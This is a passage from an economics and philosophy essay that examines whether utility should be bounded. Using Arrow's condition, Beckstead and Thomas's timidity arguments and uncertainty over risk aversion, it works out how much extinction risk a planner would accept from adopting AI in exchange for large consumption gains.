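3. If utility has no upper limit, some gamble has infinite expected utility, and so violates the second premise.

The third premise is a matter of mathematics. The second is a version of an axiom that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility, as *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) explains. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) adds another odd result, that Menger's game is better than any of its prizes. A winner would therefore always hand back the prize to play again, even though the next prize would also be worse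 than the game.

The first premise is easier to doubt. Arrow and Priebsch accept that one could exclude the troublesome gambles instead of limiting utility. But this would also exclude some probability distributions that economists use for climate change, in which extreme outcomes are fairly likely. Levy objects that nobody could pay the prizes, and puts the world's total wealth at about $10¹⁵. If Menger's game could pay no more than that, a player with log utility and no other money would value it at about $75,000, which is not an absurd amount.

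Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice imply bounded utility, although he seems not to have realised this when he first published them. *Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post, proposes modified axioms that allow unbounded utility. Menger did not think bounded utility was a satisfactory solution to the St Petersburg paradox, and suspected that people underestimate small probabilities. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, sees the proposed solutions as disguised attempts to justify a limit on utility.

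### What a limit implies for curvature

In 1965 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that if utility has an upper limit, γ cannot settle below one as consumption rises, because marginal utility would then fall too slowly. He also showed that if utility has a lower limit, γ cannot settle above one as consumption falls towards zero.

No constant γ meets both conditions, so Arrow's argument supports a γ that is below one for very poor people and rises with consumption, rather than the CRRA function in Jones's model. Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, constructs functions of this kind. The same argument supports both the upper and lower limits, though the lower limit matters less for extinction.

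Arrow's condition leaves open what happens if γ falls towards exactly one without reaching it. Suen's paper states that utility has an upper limit whenever γ stays above one at high consumption. This is not quite right, because the proof assumes that γ stays above one by some fixed margin. Suppose instead that at high consumption

γ(c) = 1 + a/log c,

where a is a positive constant. Marginal utility is then proportional to

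1 / (c·(log c)^a).

Substituting s = log c turns the integral of this over consumption into ∫ s^(−a) ds, which is finite only if a is greater than one. Utility can therefore be unbounded even though γ is always above one. It can also be bounded even though γ approaches one, which contradicts another of Suen's results.

In the next table, utility is logarithmic in consumption up to e times today's average, or about $109,000 a year, and follows this formula above that. As before, v₀ is 6 and consumption would otherwise stay at today's level.

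| a | γ at 1,000 times today's consumption | Risk ceiling for a millionfold rise | Risk ceiling for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 40.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.14 | 37.7% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 35.5% | 64.7% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 24.3% | 25.0% |

No survey or experiment could distinguish the first three rows, even if it included people who consume $40 million a year. Their ceilings are also close together for a millionfold rise in consumption, and differ much only if consumption is infinite.

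Even if Arrow is right that utility has a limit, his argument doesn't establish how high the limit is. It implies that the highest extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption is below 100%, but it gives no reason to prefer a figure of 7% to one of 70%.

### Is accepting any risk for infinite consumption absurd?

Jones argues for bounded utility by considering the extinction gamble. He finds it "unappealing" that a planner with γ of one or less would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption. He also notes that a large economic literature concentrates on γ above one.

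The literature adds little support for bounded utility, since economists mostly chose their values of γ to explain things like saving and investment. Intuition supports it more strongly, because hardly anyone would accept a 99% chance of human extinction in return for any amount of wealth.

A defender of log utility can reply that the objection depends on infinite consumption, which is physically impossible because people can only ever reach a finite amount of matter and energy. Log utility also looks cautious in some gambles with very large but finite prizes. Levy considers a 1% chance of owning all the world's wealth and a 99% chance of owning only $1. A person with γ = 0.75 would value this gamble at about $10 million, but a person with log utility would value it at $1.41.

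Extinction is different, because log utility justifies high risks of it even for finite gains. Suppose that, if humanity survived, each person could consume as much as the whole world produces today, or about 2.5 billion times today's American average. Under log utility, an extinction risk of up to 78% would be worth taking. Most people who reject a 99% risk for infinite consumption would probably reject this gamble too.

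The reply also requires complete certainty that infinite consumption is impossible. With log utility, even a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite consumption has infinite expected utility, so the planner would still accept any extinction risk short of 100%. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of preference "infinity obsession". They think current cosmology does not rule out infinite payoffs. In one of their examples, a civilisation is almost sure that such payoffs are impossible. It could build a utopia, but instead spends nearly all its resources searching for an infinite payoff, and may never stop.

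However, log utility can recommend extreme caution as well as extreme risk-taking. Jones's planner can only adopt AI now or never. If waiting is possible, extinction matters because it would end every later chance of infinite consumption. A planner who cared only about the probability of eventually reaching infinite consumption would delay AI for a thousand years to cut the extinction risk from 10% to 9.99%, provided that waiting added no danger. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that helping our descendants survive and flourish is probably the best way to promote infinite payoffs.

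If we reject γ = 1 because it accepts too much extinction risk, we also can't cite the low ceilings at γ = 2 as independent evidence for caution. This supports a broader complaint that the model only restates its assumption. On this view, bounded utility just means not caring much about enormous wealth, so of course the planner won't risk much to get it.

The complaint is fair about the existence of a ceiling, which follows directly from bounded utility. The size of the ceiling is less obvious. Few people would guess from the assumption alone that 10% growth is worth two thirds as much as a singularity when γ = 2, or that a small fall in the death rate can be worth more than infinite consumption. A ceiling based on evidence about γ from working hours or life satisfaction is also not circular, because that evidence doesn't involve extinction.

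### Refusing small risks for enormous gains

Bounded utility has strange consequences of its own. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each later exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them, the person's chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

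Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who refuses one of these exchanges timid, because they turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Someone who accepts them all is reckless, and gives up a good outcome for almost no chance of a better one. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who maximises expected utility is timid about a good exactly when their utility for it is bounded, and reckless when it is unbounded.

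In a version of the same game played with consumption, each exchange raises consumption tenfold and carries a 0.1% chance of death. With γ = 2 and v₀ = 6, a person who consumes $40,000 a year accepts three exchanges, which bring them to $40 million a year, and refuses the fourth. At that level, they would not accept more than a 1-in-7,000 chance of death even for infinite consumption.

A person with log utility accepts 997 exchanges and has a 37% chance of surviving them. They then stop too, because their life has become so valuable that another tenfold rise in consumption is no longer worth the risk. For them to continue, the devil has to offer faster growth. If each exchange squares consumption, starting from ten times today's average, they never refuse and are almost certain to die.

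The timid choices seem sensible for consumption. Someone with $40 million a year who refuses to take a one-in-5,000 risk of death for more money is not making an obvious mistake. But suppose a coin toss gives a person a million times today's average consumption on heads and today's average on tails. With γ = 2, they would give up at most four cents a year on tails to make the prize on heads infinite. That choice is harder to defend, though someone who already had the heads prize of $40 billion a year might struggle to say what more money would do for them.

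Beckstead and Thomas object mainly to limits on the value of goods other than consumption, such as extra years of happy life or the number of lives saved. They doubt that the value of additional happy years has a limit, and they find a limit on the value of lives even less plausible. Their objection therefore gives little reason to reject a limit on the utility of consumption alone.

### A limit for each person but not for the total

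Jones's planner adds up everyone's utility, so the total can grow without limit even when each person's utility is bounded. Menger's method therefore also works with people instead of money. A game that multiplies the population by 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ has infinite expected welfare for every γ. The planner would also accept any extinction risk below 100% in exchange for an infinite population, even at γ = 3. If such implications are a good reason to reject unbounded utility for consumption, they are an equally good reason to reject adding up people's welfare without limit.

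One could also limit total value, as harsimony did by making extra people less valuable in a larger population. But the objections to timidity are strongest here. If enough good lives had already existed in distant galaxies, total value would be close to its limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people on Earth would then have almost no value, even though those galaxies have nothing to do with them.

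Another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples starts with a rescue plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. An improved version saves ten times as many people, but in one of every hundred cases where the original would have worked, it saves only 999. Each further version multiplies the larger number by ten and saves one fewer person in those one-in-a-hundred cases. After 1,000 steps, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Each step looks like a clear improvement. But if 1,000 lives already brought total value close enough to its limit, the planner would have to prefer the original plan to the final one.

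### When γ is uncertain

If the planner doesn't know γ, one natural approach is to average the possible utility functions, weighting each by how likely it seems. Suppose the planner thinks that utility is logarithmic with probability p and has γ = 2 otherwise. Average utility is

p·(6 + log c) + (1 − p)·(7 − 1/c).

The first term grows without limit, so average utility does too unless p is exactly zero.

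| Probability of log utility | Ceiling for a 55-fold rise | Ceiling for a millionfold rise | Ceiling for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 27.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 29.4% | 55.2% | 100% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 69.7% | 100% |

If there is a 1% chance that utility is logarithmic, the extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption no longer has a ceiling, but the ceiling for finite gains barely changes. Consumption would still have to rise by a factor of about 10²¹⁸ to justify a 50% risk of extinction.

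Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose you and every theory of value you find at all credible rank gambles by expected utility, and you never go against a ranking on which all those theories agree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight on each, so yours is unbounded if any of theirs is.

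The same problem arises when people have different preferences, which is the case Harsanyi's theorem was originally about. If 1% of people had log utility and everyone else had γ = 2, a planner who added up their utilities would accept any extinction risk short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption, even though the other 99% would accept a risk of at most 14.3%.

For finite gains, the ceiling also depends on how the planner puts the functions on a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of the choices it implies, but it changes the function's weight in an average. The table assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same under both functions to someone on $40,000 a year. If the planner matched the functions at $10,000 instead, log utility would get four times as much weight relative to the other function. With a 10% chance of log utility,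 the ceiling for a millionfold rise would then be 45% instead of 27.5%. Matching them at $400,000 would give a ceiling of 16%. For infinite consumption, the ceiling is 100% on any fixed scale.

A scale that depends on the available options can avoid this. Suppose the planner rescales each utility function so that death is worth 0 and the best available outcome is worth 1. The overall ceiling for reaching that outcome at once is then the probability-weighted average of the two functions' ceilings. With a 10% chance of log utility, the ceiling for infinite consumption is 10% of 100% plus 90% of 14.3%, or 22.9%. But the planner's choice between two modest options could change when a much better outcome became available, even if the planner didn't choose it.

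Average utility may have no ceiling even if the planner is certain that γ is above one. Suppose the planner considers every value between 1 and 2 equally likely. The largest possible gain is 1/(γ − 1), and its average over that range is infinite, because values just above one contribute so much. For very large c, average utility grows like log(log c), as in the borderline case of a = 1 in Arrow's condition. A millionfold rise in consumption would justify a risk of 35%, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of 100%. The average gain is also infinite over the range of 1 to 1.5 that Freeman and Groom consider plausible, if the planner treats all values in it as equally likely.

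Instead of averaging, the planner could also follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Beckstead and Thomas mention this proposal, which comes from the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman. A planner who was 51% confident in γ = 2 and 49% confident in log utility would then accept a risk of up to 14.3% for infinite consumption. If the two probabilities were reversed, the limit would be 100%.
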